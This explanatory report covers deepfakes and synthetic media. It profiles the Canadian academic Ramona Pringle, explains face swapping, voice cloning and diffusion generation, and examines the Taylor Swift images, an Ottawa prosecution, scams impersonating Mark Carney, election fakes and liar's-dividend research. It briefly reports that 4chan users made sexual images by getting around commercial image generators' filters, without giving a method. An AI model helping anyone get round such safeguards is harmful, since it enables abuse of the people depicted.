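# Ramona Pringle on deepfakes, synthetic media and trust in what we see online

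## Who is Ramona Pringle, and what has she said about deepfakes?

Ramona Pringle is a Canadian media producer, journalist and associate professor at Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU), formerly Ryerson University. She has also been a technology columnist for CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. Most of her work is about how people live with digital technology, whether in games, in classrooms or in relationships that begin online. Deepfakes, a related subject, are images, recordings and videos in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. Since 2017, making them has gone from a hobby on one internet forum to something a person can do on a phone.

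Searches found no article, radio column or television interview in which Pringle discusses deepfakes. They covered her name and three events: the arrival of one-minute voice cloning in 2017, the spread of face-swap apps in early 2018 and the sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift in January 2024. She may well have discussed the subject on air without the searches finding it, since live columns often leave no transcript. The searches also did not cover all of CBC's archive or pair her name with the 2025 Canadian election. This report therefore cannot describe her views on deepfakes, any remedies she has proposed or whether she has changed her mind.

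### Career and current posts

Pringle studied film and video at York University in Toronto and then took a master's degree at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program. She acted in films, including *Cinderella Man*, and hosted a CBC pop culture show, *The X*. She turned to technology as a subject with *Digital Nation*, a project of the American documentary series *Frontline*. She was its interactive producer and developed "Your Stories", a section that featured material from the public. She later created *Rdigitalife*, a web series of interviews about people and technology.

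Her own best-known work is *Avatar Secrets*, an interactive documentary for the iPad that she wrote and directed. It follows her into the online game *World of Warcraft* and is about the appeal of virtual worlds. An avatar is a figure that a player openly adopts, unlike a forged likeness of someone else.

Her biographies disagree about which posts she still holds, and most are undated. Her university post is the best supported. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Ramona Pringle*, her staff profile, lists her as an associate professor. Its list of projects looks old, but the university gave her the same rank in an October 2024 news item. She also directs the Innovation Studio, a network of incubators (programmes that help new ventures get started) at The Creative School, the university's faculty for media and design. Her speakers' agency, in NSB's *Ramona Pringle*, and a trade association for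 digital media companies, in Interactive Ontario's *Ramona Pringle*, both list her in that role.

It is less certain whether Pringle is still a CBC columnist. NSB describes her as a current columnist, while Interactive Ontario writes that she "has been" one. NSB's profile is probably the later of the two, because it mentions an award from 2023 and the latest date in Interactive Ontario's is 2021. That only slightly favours NSB's description, because the agency sells her talks and has an incentive to list a famous employer as current. An older biography at The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, describes the column as covering current affairs and the effects of technology and social media on people's lives, "from work to relationships".

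Pringle has served on the board of MediaSmarts, a Canadian charity that teaches digital media literacy, including how to judge whether something online is true. Interactive Ontario lists her as a board member, but NSB describes her service as past, so she has most likely left. The role connects her to an organisation with an obvious interest in fakes, but it isn't evidence of what she argued there.

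### Her record on AI

Pringle's clearest connection with AI is Future Makers, a programme for people who work in the creative industries. It grew out of *Communities Create*, a participatory project she hosted and produced during the COVID pandemic. The City of Toronto's Creative Technology Office and The Creative School run Future Makers together. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Future Makers* describes the programme's purpose as education, collaboration and experimentation where creativity meets technology. According to NSB, the programme brings creators, industry leaders and academics together to explore the use of AI in creative practice.

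The programme held a week of talks, workshops and exhibits in October 2024. In Toronto Metropolitan University's *Exploring the edges of creative technology, together* (2024), Pringle speaks as co-founder and, in a welcoming tone, presents the week as a chance for creators to try new tools and meet industry leaders.

In an undated Toronto Life article, *How The Creative School is transforming education for an uncertain future*, Pringle argues that the school is preparing students for "a very unpredictable future" as well as for an industry. She proposes strengthening core skills and flexibility so that graduates are excited by change and treat it "as fuel".

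NSB's summaries of her talks also present education as Pringle's remedy when technology disrupts work or schooling. One, on how education should respond to automation, cites a forecast that robotics and AI could displace as much as 40 per cent of the human workforce over the coming decades, with journalism among the fields at risk. Another describes a talk for parents and teachers that recommends creativity, empathy, adaptability, resilience and curiosity, and aims to demystify AI so that children can use it as a tool and a toy. These summaries are an agency's advertisements rather than transcripts, but they agree with what she told Toronto Life.

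These remarks don't establish a position on deepfakes, or show that Pringle sees media literacy as the cure. Learning to adapt is advice for someone whose job is changing, and it doesn't address the problem of a woman whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic video. Pringle's general optimism about creative tools also leaves open what she would want the law or the platforms to do for that woman.

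### What counts as a deepfake

Synthetic media is the broad term for images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive with them. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A sexual deepfake shows a person nude or in a sexual act without their consent. A voice clone is a model of one person's voice, built from recordings, that can speak any text.

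In everyday usage, "deepfake" has a looser meaning. *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* (2026), from Pringle's university, Toronto Metropolitan University, includes text as well as pictures and sound. Broadcasters often apply the word to any realistic AI video, even one with no real person in it.

The name "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who went by "deepfakes", according to the American public radio report *In An Era Of Fake News, Advancing Face-Swap Apps Blur More Lines* (KAXE, 2018). Samantha Cole, a journalist at the technology site Motherboard, drew wide attention to the user's forum in December 2017. People there posted fake pornography with the faces of celebrities and, according to PRI (2018), sometimes of former partners.

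### How a face swap works

Early face swaps needed many pictures. PRI described an algorithm that takes hundreds of photographs of one person and blends that person's face into existing footage of someone else's body.

In the classic version, software first finds and aligns the faces in all the photographs and video frames. It then trains a neural network made of an encoder and two decoders. The encoder, E, reduces any face to a short list of numbers that captures its expression, angle and lighting, and a decoder rebuilds a face from such a list. The software trains one decoder, D₁, only on pictures of the person whose face the forger wants to insert, and the other, D₂, only on pictures of the performer in the footage. Training adjusts the whole network until D₁(E(x)) closely matches every picture x of the first person, and D₂(E(y)) closely matches every picture y of the performer.

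The forger then runs a frame y of the performer through the encoder as before, but sends the resulting numbers to D₁ instead of D₂. Both faces go through the same encoder, so a smile produces roughly the same numbers whoever is smiling, and D₁(E(y)) is the first person's face with the performer's expression. The software pastes that face into the frame, matches the skin tone and edges, and moves on to the next frame.

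Hundreds of pictures are easier to find of a film star than of a private person, which protected private people at first. But within about a year of the first reports of deepfakes, apps could "strip" the clothes from any woman in a photograph, according to MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020). Newer face-swap programs can also work from a single picture, because their developers have already trained the network on many faces and it does not have to learn each new one from scratch.

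### How a voice clone works

A face swap doesn't change the sound, so a forger who wants someone to appear to say something new must also fake the voice. Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal and an early developer of voice-copying software, announced in April 2017 that it could copy a voice from a one-minute recording. Adobe had shown a similar system, Project VoCo, the previous November, but that one required 20 minutes of audio, as The Next Web (2017) reported. Lyrebird's clone could say words the speaker had never recorded, and the company could also vary the intonation. As a demonstration, it released a fake conversation between Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. New Hampshire Public Radio's *New Software Can Mimic Anyone's Voice* (2017) played part of it in May.

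Lyrebird's product was less polished than its announcement suggested. A Global News reporter tried it by reading 60 sentences aloud, which would take most people several minutes. The reporter found the fake audio and video of the time hard to call totally convincing but expected them to get smoother, which they did.

To make modern voice clones, developers first train a model on recordings of many speakers, with transcripts, so that it learns how text becomes speech in general. The software then takes a short sample of the target's voice and stores its traits, such as pitch, timbre, accent and pace, as a list of numbers. When someone types a sentence, the model uses the text and those numbers to work out how the sound should vary from moment to moment, then produces the audio. A few seconds of clear speech can now be enough, because the sample only has to pick out one voice among the many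 kinds the model can already produce, and most people who have posted a video of themselves have published that much.

People saw the dangers at the start. Scientific American, writing about Lyrebird, raised the possibility that such software could make recordings unusable as evidence in court. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher, told the magazine that it would probably still be possible to detect tampered audio, but he would not promise "that everybody will check".

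By 2026 the same technique had reached ordinary newsrooms. The Local News Research Project's *Can AI voice cloning benefit journalism and be ethical* (2026) treats voice cloning as a tool local news outlets might legitimately use, and warns that audiences could be confused if reporters don't disclose which audio is AI-generated.

### How AI generates a whole image or video

An image generator can make a picture from a description alone, without the footage that a face swap requires. Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a very large collection of captioned images and add random specks, or noise, to each image in stages until only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the added noise from the noisy image and its caption.

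Once the program can do this well, it runs the process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, estimates which part does not fit the user's description, removes a little of that part and repeats. After dozens of steps, the noise has become a picture that nobody took. Video generators treat a whole clip in much the same way, working on many frames together so that a face or a car stays the same from one moment to the next.

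OpenAI made this possible for anyone with a smartphone in September 2025 by launching its video model Sora 2. According to WBUR (2025), clips soon flooded social media. One showed a figure skater landing a triple axel with a cat on her head, another the video game character Mario in a police chase, and a third a fake news interview about food stamps. WBUR called all of these deepfakes. In the stricter sense, a deepfake depicts a real person, so the Mario clip is only synthetic media, as is the interview if its speaker was invented. The interview could still mislead viewers about a real benefit programme.

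The quality has improved along with the convenience. An expert in CTV News' *Tips from a tech expert on spotting AI-generated fakes* said many people find it increasingly hard to tell the output of Veo 3, Google's video model, from real footage, even when they "lean in".

To show a particular person, a generator needs a record of what that person looks like. Its training pictures may already include enough images of very famous people. For anyone else, the user can supply a photograph or two if the software accepts them. A company can refuse such requests in its own app, but it can't block them when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

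## What harm do sexual deepfakes and impersonation scams do?

Sexual deepfakes harm the people they depict, whether or not anyone believes the images are real, while impersonation scams mostly harm the people they deceive, who lose money.

### The Taylor Swift images

The best-known sexual deepfakes are images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread on X, formerly Twitter, in late January 2024. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to 4chan, an anonymous forum where users held daily contests to make sexual pictures of famous women by getting around the filters of commercial image generators. The images appeared there in early January, then moved to the messaging app Telegram and on to X, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. Ben Decker, who runs the threat intelligence firm Memetica, dated one of them to 6 January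 or earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches* (2024).

It is less certain which software made the pictures. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* pointed to Designer, a Microsoft image generator that members of the Telegram group were using. NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* noted that the pictures carried a mark from a website long known for fake celebrity nudes. Both reports could be right, since a site can add its mark to pictures it has only reposted.

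The fake images of Taylor Swift began to spread widely on X on Wednesday 24 January. One post from a verified account drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024). NBC News reported 27 million views in 19 hours. The two outlets may have checked at different times or followed different posts. X also counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. In both reports, the most visible post stayed up for most of a day. In some regions, X's list of trending topics promoted the phrase "Taylor Swift AI" while people argued about the post.

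Swift's fans flooded the relevant hashtags with ordinary clips of her performing and reported the accounts sharing the fakes. Some fans credited this mass reporting with getting the images taken down. Early on Friday, X announced that it was removing every image it had identified, in a statement quoted by CBS News' *Taylor Swift deepfakes spread online, sparking outrage*. X then blocked searches for her name, but anyone who put the name in quotation marks or misspelled it slightly could still find posts.

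X restored the search on Monday 29 January. Microsoft added protections to Designer at about the same time, but the Telegram channel kept sharing pictures made with other tools, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024). On 30 January people were still asking for new Swift deepfakes on 4chan. The first big post came down in under a day, but there is no known date by which all the images were gone.

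### The Ottawa investigation

In CBC News' *AI deepfakes of dozens of Canadian women in violent and sexual images* (29 May 2026), women across Canada described feeling confused, violated and terrified. Someone had allegedly taken pictures from their social media profiles and used AI to turn them into realistic photos and videos of sexual acts and violence.

Ottawa police announced charges against two men the same day. A 60-year-old from Maitland, Nova Scotia, faces 79 counts: 25 each of harassment, uttering threats, and publishing or possessing obscene material, plus four related to child sexual abuse material. A 38-year-old from West Nipissing, Ontario, faces seven counts, including two of publishing an intimate image without consent, according to the Ottawa Police Service's *Multi-jurisdictional investigation into alleged online exploitation and harassment; two men charged* (2026). The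 Crown has yet to prove these allegations, and it was unclear when police announced the charges whether the two men were connected.

The investigation began with one complaint in September 2025, and for nearly four months officers did not know who the suspect was. An Airbnb reservation eventually led them to a suspect, according to court documents obtained for CBC News' *How Ottawa police tracked down suspects in AI deepfake investigation* (2026). Police arrested the Nova Scotia man on 12 February 2026 and allege offences going back to August 2020.

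His charges concern 25 people, but more women may be affected. CP24's *Ottawa police charge 2 men for alleged use of AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that investigators had identified at least 50 victims aged 16 to 55, 27 of them in Ottawa. In June an inspector raised the estimate to about 59 in an interview with Jorge Antunes for *More charges possible for accused in deepfake pornography case, police say* in the northern newspaper Nunatsiaq News.

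One woman who is not among the complainants in the court documents was the Nova Scotia man's neighbour in Nunavut more than a decade ago. Antunes reported in *Man with Nunavut ties faces charges over alleged deep fake pornography* that she described a manipulated picture showing her being tortured with a gun to her head. She also said about 30 people who consider themselves his victims discuss the case in a group chat.

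### What a famous target can do

Swift could afford to sue, and millions of strangers did the work for her of finding the images, proving they were fake and persuading people to care. Within about a week, X had changed its search, Microsoft had altered its software and the White House press secretary had called on Congress to legislate.

A private person may not learn for years that sexual deepfakes of her exist if nobody she knows admits to visiting the website that hosts them. To get such images removed, victims often pay people to search for them and demand that each site take them down, the law professor Suzie Dunn told The Tyee (2026). Dunn was speaking after people had used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised pictures of real people. Grok immediately posted the pictures publicly on X, so strangers could download copies before the people pictured knew they existed.

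The attacker may also be more persistent. 404 Media described a woman without a celebrity's money or influence who was targeted by what seemed to be a single man. He ran an Instagram account devoted to her and appeared to have posted explicit fakes of her across the popular deepfake and pornography sites. A crowd of fans might have buried those posts, but a target without one has to keep reporting them for as long as the attacker keeps posting.

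Swift's fame brought the pictures a far larger audience. It didn't protect her from the original harm, but she could get a quick response afterward. According to Graphika, she wasn't the public figure 4chan's users targeted most often.

Sexual deepfakes harm their victims whether or not the victims are famous or anyone is fooled. Research cited by The Tyee found that the psychological impact can be very similar to that of having real intimate images shared, and each new viewing can repeat the harm. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said of the women in the Ottawa case, "They don't know who has seen these images or for what purpose." Antunes quoted him in *Federal justice minister calls alleged deepfake porn crimes 'heinous'*, after a vote on Bill C-16, which would make it a crime to produce such images. Sexual deepfakes can also make it hard for a woman to stay online or keep a job,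 as the law professor Danielle Citron told Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) for *The State of Deepfakes*. An employer or neighbour who comes across a deepfake of a private person probably hasn't seen news reports explaining that it is fake.

### Are 96 to 98 per cent of deepfakes sexual?

The lower of these two figures comes from Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. By July 2019 they had found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 14,056 (96 per cent) were sexual, with 13,254 on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 on mainstream pornography sites. Everyone depicted on the five largest dedicated sites was a woman, and almost all were actresses or musicians.

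The higher figure, from 2023, comes from another security business, Security Hero, which examined 95,820 videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites, and classed 98 per cent of the videos as pornographic (Euronews, 2023). It reported that women made up 99 per cent of the people targeted. Both teams used similar methods, according to FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking organisation that examined the figures in February 2026 after politicians there quoted them.

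Both totals are incomplete. Henry Ajder acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that his team had largely skipped the dark web and had seldom looked beyond the English-speaking internet. Both teams counted videos, leaving out voice clones, still pictures like the ones of Swift, and anything people sent privately. The method is also more likely to find pornography, because websites devoted to sexual deepfakes hold many in one place, whereas a fake advertisement may vanish in hours.

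Other counts from 2023 suggest that Security Hero missed many deepfakes. WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported about 113,000 uploads to sites carrying sexual deepfakes in the first nine months of that year. That is more than Security Hero's total for all kinds of deepfake, though some uploads may have been copies. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) reported that one site, MrDeepFakes, held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views.

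FactCheckNI judged that evidence supports the 98 per cent claim. That is reasonable as a description of what Security Hero found in 2023, but it is weak support for a statement about 2026. Since 2023, Sora 2 has reached the public, and scammers have taken to faking politicians and newsreaders. The current sexual share of deepfakes is unknown, and it would be a poor measure of harm even if it were known. Adding 100,000 non-sexual deepfakes to Security Hero's collection would have cut the sexual share from 98 to 48 per cent without reducing the number of victims. The finding that the targets are overwhelmingly women is better supported, at least for the sites that the two teams searched.

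### How the 2025 election scam worked

In the same month as the sexual images, a fake video of Swift promoted a nonexistent giveaway of Le Creuset cookware. The video used her face to lure her admirers, who were the people at risk. Scammers used Mark Carney in the same way during Canada's 2025 federal election campaign, when he was prime minister and Liberal leader.

Meta has blocked news on Facebook in Canada since 2023, in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers. Nearly 57 per cent of Canadians still used Facebook for news and current affairs, according to a survey cited in *Facebook is being flooded with deepfake news reports about Mark Carney* (Patriquin, 2025). People looking for news there could therefore come across a fake CBC story with no genuine CBC post to compare it with.

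The scam began on Facebook, where one page, Money Mindset, used the CBC/Radio-Canada logo and bought five French-language advertisements for about $1,000 in total. Each ran for one to four hours, and together they appeared about 10,000 times. Some pages also advertised shoes, probably to pass as ordinary shops.

The advertisement was a sensational headline or a deepfake video made to look like a CBC or CTV newscast. Patriquin described a three-minute example with a fake version of the CBC anchor Rosemary Barton. It cut to a fake Elon Musk on a fake episode of Joe Rogan's podcast, accusing a fake Carney of lying about a "passive income" scheme that never existed.

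Someone who clicked could arrive at a copy of CBC's website. The scammers had taken much of the material from real journalism, including a CBC article about Carney's assets, and had turned the TikTok video that went with it into a deepfake. This undermined the common advice to check a story by searching for it, because a careful reader who looked up a quotation from the fake article might find it in a real one and feel reassured.

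The last stage was a contact form, followed by a request for an initial investment, typically around $350. The supposed investment platform went by names such as CanFirst, TrueNorth and Quantum AI, and the scammers claimed that Carney, another party leader or the government had endorsed it.

### How many people saw it

These details come mainly from *Social media platforms host and profit from scams* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Canadian research group Media Ecosystem Observatory and the Digital Forensic Research Lab. The researchers found the advertisements by monitoring platforms, searching for keywords and following up tips from the public. By 18 April they had identified more than 40 Facebook pages and seven deepfake videos of Carney. As of 16 April, Meta had disabled only about 40 per cent of the pages, and new ones were appearing daily. The true number is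 probably higher, because Meta deletes most advertisements from its public archive when it takes them down.

Lavigne and colleagues also surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,656 Canadians. They asked whether people had seen a post or webpage in the past month that imitated a legitimate news source. The results were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Had seen one | 24% of respondents |
| Had not | 51% of respondents |
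| Unsure | 24% of respondents |
| Recognised it as fake at once | 60% of those who had seen one |
| Realised only later | 40% of those who had seen one |

So about one respondent in ten was taken in at first, but that is only a rough guide to how many people this scam deceived. The question covered any imitation of a news outlet, with or without AI, and some of those who "realised later" may have scrolled past without thinking much about the post. On the other hand, anyone who still believed the fake would have answered that they had seen nothing or weren't sure.

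The researchers also read 770 comments on the advertisements, and about three quarters warned that the content was fake. The researchers cautioned that people who spot a fraud may be more likely to comment. They didn't measure how many people paid, so the study can't show how much money the advertisements brought in.

### Cloned voices on the telephone

In the emergency scam, often called the grandparent scam, a caller claims to be a grandchild who has been in an accident or is under arrest and needs cash for bail. An accomplice may pose as a lawyer or police officer and insist on secrecy, which keeps the victim from ringing the rest of the family. A voice clone can make the caller sound like the real grandchild.

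In March 2023, The Washington Post reported that a couple in their seventies in Regina, Canada, withdrew $3,000 after a phone call led them to believe their grandson was in jail. They went to a second bank branch for more, but the manager stopped them because another customer had received a similar call and learned that the voice was fake.

Voice-cloning scams are hard to count because few people record their calls, and scammers were impersonating grandchildren before voice cloning existed. A stranger crying on a bad phone line can be convincing, so a victim's certainty about the voice doesn't prove that it was cloned.

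National fraud figures don't show how much money people lose to AI scams either. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre recorded losses of roughly $638 million in 2024 and estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of victims report the fraud. Its published totals group cases by the story the criminal told, such as an investment, a romance or an emergency, and don't separate those that involved AI. Someone who lost money to the fake Carney would be counted under investment fraud, along with people who fell for a plain email.

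## Do deepfakes change elections or weaken trust in genuine recordings?

The success of a political deepfake is much harder to observe than that of a scam, because it depends on changing what people believe or how they vote rather than on getting somebody to pay. Reports about political deepfakes often conflate three claims: that many people saw the video, that they believed it and that it changed votes. The first is fairly easy to check because platforms publish view counts. To check the second, researchers would have to ask viewers what they think happened. To check the third, they would have to compare how people who saw the fake voted with how similar people who didn't see it voted.

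### The fake Carney car ban

On 27 April 2025, the day before Canada's federal election, a video of Mark Carney spread widely on TikTok. In it, he appeared to announce that the government would soon phase out older vehicles. EDMO Ireland's fact check *Debunked* (2025) described this as a ban on cars made before 2000. The video's creator took footage of a March speech about American tariffs and generated the new words with Fish Audio, a free voice-cloning tool. The claim was somewhat plausible because Canada did plan to make all new cars zero-emission by 2035. The post carried TikTok's label for AI-generated content, and Fish Audio's name was visible in the video.

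The video reached a large audience. The original had more than two million TikTok views and 83,000 shares, according to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, and Radio-Canada reported three million views in one day. But much of the attention came after the vote on 28 April. Two X posts from 4 May drew about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. On 5 May, a TikTok commentator with almost 200,000 followers presented the ban as real, without showing the video, and drew almost four million more views.

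Some people seem to have believed the video. Under both the original and the commentator's video, DFRLab found comments from users who didn't seem to suspect a fake. Comments can't show what share of viewers were fooled, since most people who watch a clip don't write one. The video seems to have spread partly because it alarmed Americans, who thought Canada was adopting such a rule but couldn't vote there. No one measured how many Canadian voters saw the clip before polling day or whether any of them changed their minds.

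Researchers have better figures for still images in the same election. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector (software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file) over 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April. It flagged 5.9 per cent of the images. The researchers count any AI-generated image as a deepfake, so that share includes jokes and artwork that show no real person.

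The detector also makes mistakes. In a test on 1,220 images that the team had checked by hand, it correctly identified 99.2 per cent of the real images and 77.9 per cent of the fakes. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of fakes would be (5.9 − 0.8) ÷ (77.9 − 0.8), or about 6.6 per cent. Roughly one in eight flagged images would be genuine.

Politically harmful fakes accounted for only 0.1 per cent of all views on X. Realistic fabricated images were rarer than most other kinds but drew more views than mocking or hateful ones, so the low overall share could hide a few widely viewed fakes. The study did not cover video or TikTok, so it excludes the Carney clip.

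### The fakes aimed at the 2026 midterms

The campaign before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 shows that view counts can mean little. From early September, clips appeared on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. Others imitated news reports. In *俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉*, 黃 (2026) reported from Taiwan that one clip, with a CBS News logo, falsely accused the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff of hiding eight properties. 黃 also summarised a Bloomberg investigation, which found that the operation behind the clips had targeted Democrats in 29 of 36 races for governor and 20 of 35 for the Senate.

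Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, attributed the celebrity clips to a Russian network called Matryoshka, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Some clips got up to 200,000 views in an hour and then stopped gaining views, and they drew almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), concluded that Russian operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the numbers. It is therefore doubtful that many people saw these clips.

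A second Russian network, which researchers call Storm-1516, probably did better. On 20 October a new account on X posted two videos making a baseless accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that 15 suspected bots shared the post at once, that three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves about 12 hours later, and that it had roughly 857,000 views within a day. X suspended the original account and one of the large ones, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

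In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) described Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. He won, but his victory is weak evidence about the fakes' effect, because he might have won by more without them. A narrow defeat would have been just as hard to interpret.

Political fakes may have aims other than winning people over. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever." He thinks such operations reinforce beliefs that people already hold. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence company Alethea, said that fakes released in the last days of a campaign are meant to affect turnout by provoking anger or fear. A poll that asked only whether voters had switched sides would not detect that effect.

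American campaigns made AI advertisements too. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors political advertising, identified 220 of them, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. In one, from the Republican Party's Senate committee, a fake Talarico read posts that the real Talarico had written. A viewer who thought the footage was real could still get an accurate idea of what he had posted.

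### Do people believe political deepfakes?

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick measured belief more directly in an experiment reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), using a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. They randomly assigned 2,005 people in the United Kingdom to watch a four-second clip with the insult, a 26-second clip, or the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. They then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

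About half said no, a third didn't know and 16 per cent said yes. The two deceptive clips fooled no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure. Between 35 and 37 per cent of those who saw the clips were unsure, compared with about 28 per cent of those who saw the full video with the reveal. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. That link is less secure than the difference between the groups, because the researchers controlled which video people saw but not whether they felt unsure.

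A newer American experiment found that deepfakes fooled far more people. In June 2026 researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 people how they would vote on an invented ballot measure, showed each of them a real or fake video arguing for or against it, and asked again. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reported that almost 60 per cent of those who saw a deepfake thought it was real. Real and fake videos changed opinions by similar amounts, with no statistically significant difference.

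Much of the gap between 16 and 60 per cent comes from the different questions. The British participants had to accept that a former president had used a crude insult, while the Americans only had to accept that someone had argued about a ballot measure. Better software may also explain some of the gap. The Utah result doesn't show that a fake could swing a real election. The ballot measure was invented, so nobody had a prior opinion on it. If the groups were equal, only about 158 people saw each video, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between real and fake.

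Its most worrying result is that only half of the people who saw a real video said it was authentic, while the rest thought it was fake or couldn't tell.

### The liar's dividend and the Reagan advertisement

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that some people would benefit from this kind of doubt, and they called the benefit the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that software can forge a convincing recording, someone caught on a genuine one can call it a forgery. The accused person doesn't have to prove it, only raise enough doubt to blunt the scandal. Chesney and Citron also predicted that teaching the public about deepfakes would make these false denials more plausible.

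People often cite Donald Trump's reaction to an Ontario government advertisement in October 2025 as an example. The advertisement used the voice of Ronald Reagan, the Republican president of the 1980s, criticising tariffs. On 23 October Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over it and wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the advertisement "is FAKE". The sentence that PolitiFact quoted doesn't mention AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Humiliated as 'AI-Generated Reagan Ad' Rant Backfires*, Trump did suggest that AI might have been used, but he stated as fact only that the advertisement was fake.

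The voice was Reagan's, from a 1987 radio address. 105.9 The Region's *Fact File* (2025) confirmed that the words were authentic, though the advertisement joined together different parts of the speech. It also left out that Reagan announced new tariffs on goods from Japan in the same address, as PolitiFact noted. He accused Japan of failing to enforce a trade deal and presented the tariffs as a special case. A critic could reasonably have called the editing misleading, but it was wrong to call the recording fake.

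The case fits Chesney and Citron's argument only loosely. They describe a liar who escapes blame for his own words, while Trump was rejecting a dead president's words because they were inconvenient for his trade policy. It is also unclear whether he gained anything. He ended the talks himself, so their end doesn't show that anyone believed him, and fact-checkers contradicted him within a day. Measuring a liar's dividend would have required asking people who heard the accusation whether they now doubted the recording.

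### Recordings as a check on what people say

Fact-checkers could settle the matter because the 1987 address still existed. Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings have long supported public knowledge in this way. Most of what people know about public events comes from other people's accounts. When those accounts conflict, a recording can correct the false one. Speakers who know they might be recorded also have a reason to be honest and careful, even if nobody checks.

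Rini argues that both effects weaken if people stop treating recordings as authoritative. The damage would then extend well beyond faked events. For example, a minister describing a private meeting would have less reason to fear being contradicted by a participant's recording, and the public would have less reason to trust the minister's account.

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote disputes the history behind this worry in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023). People have manipulated photographs since the early days of photography, and he argues that trust in them has always depended on social practices, such as newsrooms checking where a picture came from. The Reagan case gives some support to both philosophers. The old recording corrected a false claim, but only because an archive had kept it and journalists compared the two. A clip that a stranger filmed on a phone last week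 has no such history.

### Does crying fake work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, is the largest test of the liar's dividend. It reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal from text or video, then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In some responses the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in others he or she tried to rally supporters by calling the story an opponent's smear.

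Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They largely failed against video. They also didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

That is reassuring about recordings, but the researchers collected their data before Sora 2 put realistic video generation on people's phones. People may now believe denials they would have found absurd then. The Utah participants' doubts about real videos suggest this, but none of them heard a politician deny anything, so the study doesn't overturn the earlier result. Neither study tested whether public figures lie more freely when they expect people to distrust recordings, which is the question that matters most for Rini's argument.

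### Would cheap fakes do just as well?

Sceptics reply that political deception has never required AI. In 2019 someone slowed down a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk, and the altered version spread widely. PolitiFact found that people spreading election misinformation in 2024 still relied mostly on older methods, such as staged or misrepresented images. The American Prospect (2026) judged that the fakes voters encountered in 2024, including a New Hampshire robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice, had limited impact.

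An experiment supports them. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed invented scandals to more than 5,700 Americans. The deepfake videos convinced many of them, but no more than the same stories did as text or audio. Similarly, one of the most-viewed versions of the Carney hoax was just a man repeating the claim to his phone. Even one of the Russian midterm videos, a fake newscast about the Ohio candidate Sherrod Brown, was a "fairly low-tech fake", the forensics researcher Hany Farid said in the Associated Press story that MPR News republished.

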